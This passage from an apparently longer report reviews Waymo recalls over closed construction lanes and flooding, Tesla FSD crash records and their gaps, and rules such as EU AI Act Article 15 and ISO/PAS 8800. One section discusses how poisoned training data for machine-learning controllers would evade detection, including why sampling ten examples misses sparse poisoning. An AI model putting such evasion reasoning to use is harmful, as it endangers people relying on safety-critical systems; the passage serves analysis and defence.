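The first recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's account, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says its vehicles entered construction zones 13 times. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs that closed a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles drove between the cones that marked a closed lane on 18 May. According to Waymo, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The two causes may have acted together.

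Failing to recognise the cones is a perception error. If a car recognises them but drives between them to avoid something else, the error is in its planning software. The filing does not separate the incidents by cause or give an assumed limit on the perception error, so it is not evidence of an exceeded error margin either.

The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars when they detected that they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand and let remote staff help more. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), the company said it had found "an area of improvement" and had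 restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, three days before the last three incidents, Waymo had released an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

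| What Waymo did | What followed |
|---|---|
| April: restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures | seven entries on 18 May |
| June: installed the recall software on every driverless vehicle | eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November: released a further update | three incidents on 9 November |
| November: stopped freeway trips nationwide | no freeway trips, so no test of a remedy |

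The June remedy did not prevent further entries. It is unclear whether the remedy made them rarer, because the filings do not include the number of closures the cars passed correctly. The November recall covers more vehicles, 4,488 in all, and includes a newer generation of the driving system, so some of the later incidents may have had different causes.

The day after the last three incidents, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn incidents. At the end of November, Rivers said the company was still working on a final remedy. A separate recall on the same day, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed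 traffic by hand, already had a final remedy. Waymo told reporters that both recalls were standard steps in validating its technology and that its cars make roads safer.

A recall in May shows a different weakness, an inadequate response to a detected hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads Waymo's cars could slow down without stopping after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. On 20 April, one drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio.

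### What the records leave out

Calculating a crash rate from these nine crashes requires the number of miles Teslas drove in fog, glare and dust with FSD engaged. The rate would be one crash per million miles if they drove nine million miles, but one per hundred million if they drove 900 million. Even a complete answer to the July letter would not supply this figure, because Tesla was asked to break down its mileage by month and driving mode but not by weather.

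The count may also be too low. Tesla told the investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A company can also affect the count by how it defines a crash involving the system. The July letter includes any crash in which FSD was engaged at any point in the last 15 seconds, so a crash still counts if the car hands over control just before impact.

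Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe an investigation that found three more deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's driver assistance systems was reported as engaged. They question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted federal records. A report that the system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash, and readers cannot tell whether it did without the description of events.

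Crash records alone make monitors look worse than they are, because they leave out most successful interventions. If a monitor warns of fog in time and the driver brakes, nobody files a crash report. Company averages can make a system look better than it is, because they can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and this can be true while they handle closed freeway lanes badly, because closed lanes make up a small part of their driving.

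Poisoning would be even harder to find in such records. None of the accidents, investigations and recalls described here has been traced to poisoned data, but this is weak evidence that poisoning never happens, since the investigators were not looking for it. The case that poisoning can endanger a real machine rests on the proofs and experiments in the earlier sections. Tesla was asked in the July letter for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. If an attacker had altered one example in a hundred, a sample of ten would contain none of the altered examples about 90 percent of the time.

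To confirm that poisoned design data caused a failure, investigators would need an untouched copy of the data or other evidence that the stored records differ from what the sensors measured. They would also have to show that a controller designed from the true data would have behaved differently. Attackers have sabotaged control systems by other means. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant by taking over their controllers during operation.

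### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit law on these matters. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Their instructions must state their level of accuracy. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and the article suggests redundancy, such as backup plans, for this purpose. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

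The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as safety components of power and water supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

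ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, deals with AI components in cars that perform badly or malfunction. Developers who follow it specify the conditions a component has to handle, manage data sets systematically and keep checking safety after release. Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a contract or regulator requires it. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, a separate standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

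The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published non-binding guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under this guidance, applicants should define the operating conditions for which they have shown that a component works, and monitor in flight whether its inputs stay within those conditions. They should also assess security threats specific to machine learning, including poisoned data. The agency began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025.

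Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued non-binding joint principles in December 2025 for AI in operational technology, the systems that run factories, power grids and water works. The agencies warn about poisoned data and about models that lose accuracy as a plant changes. They advise operators to keep humans responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the plant can fail safely or run without the AI.

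None of these documents sets a numerical error margin or a time limit for a monitor to respond when the margin is exceeded. The developer has to choose both and justify them to a regulator or customer.
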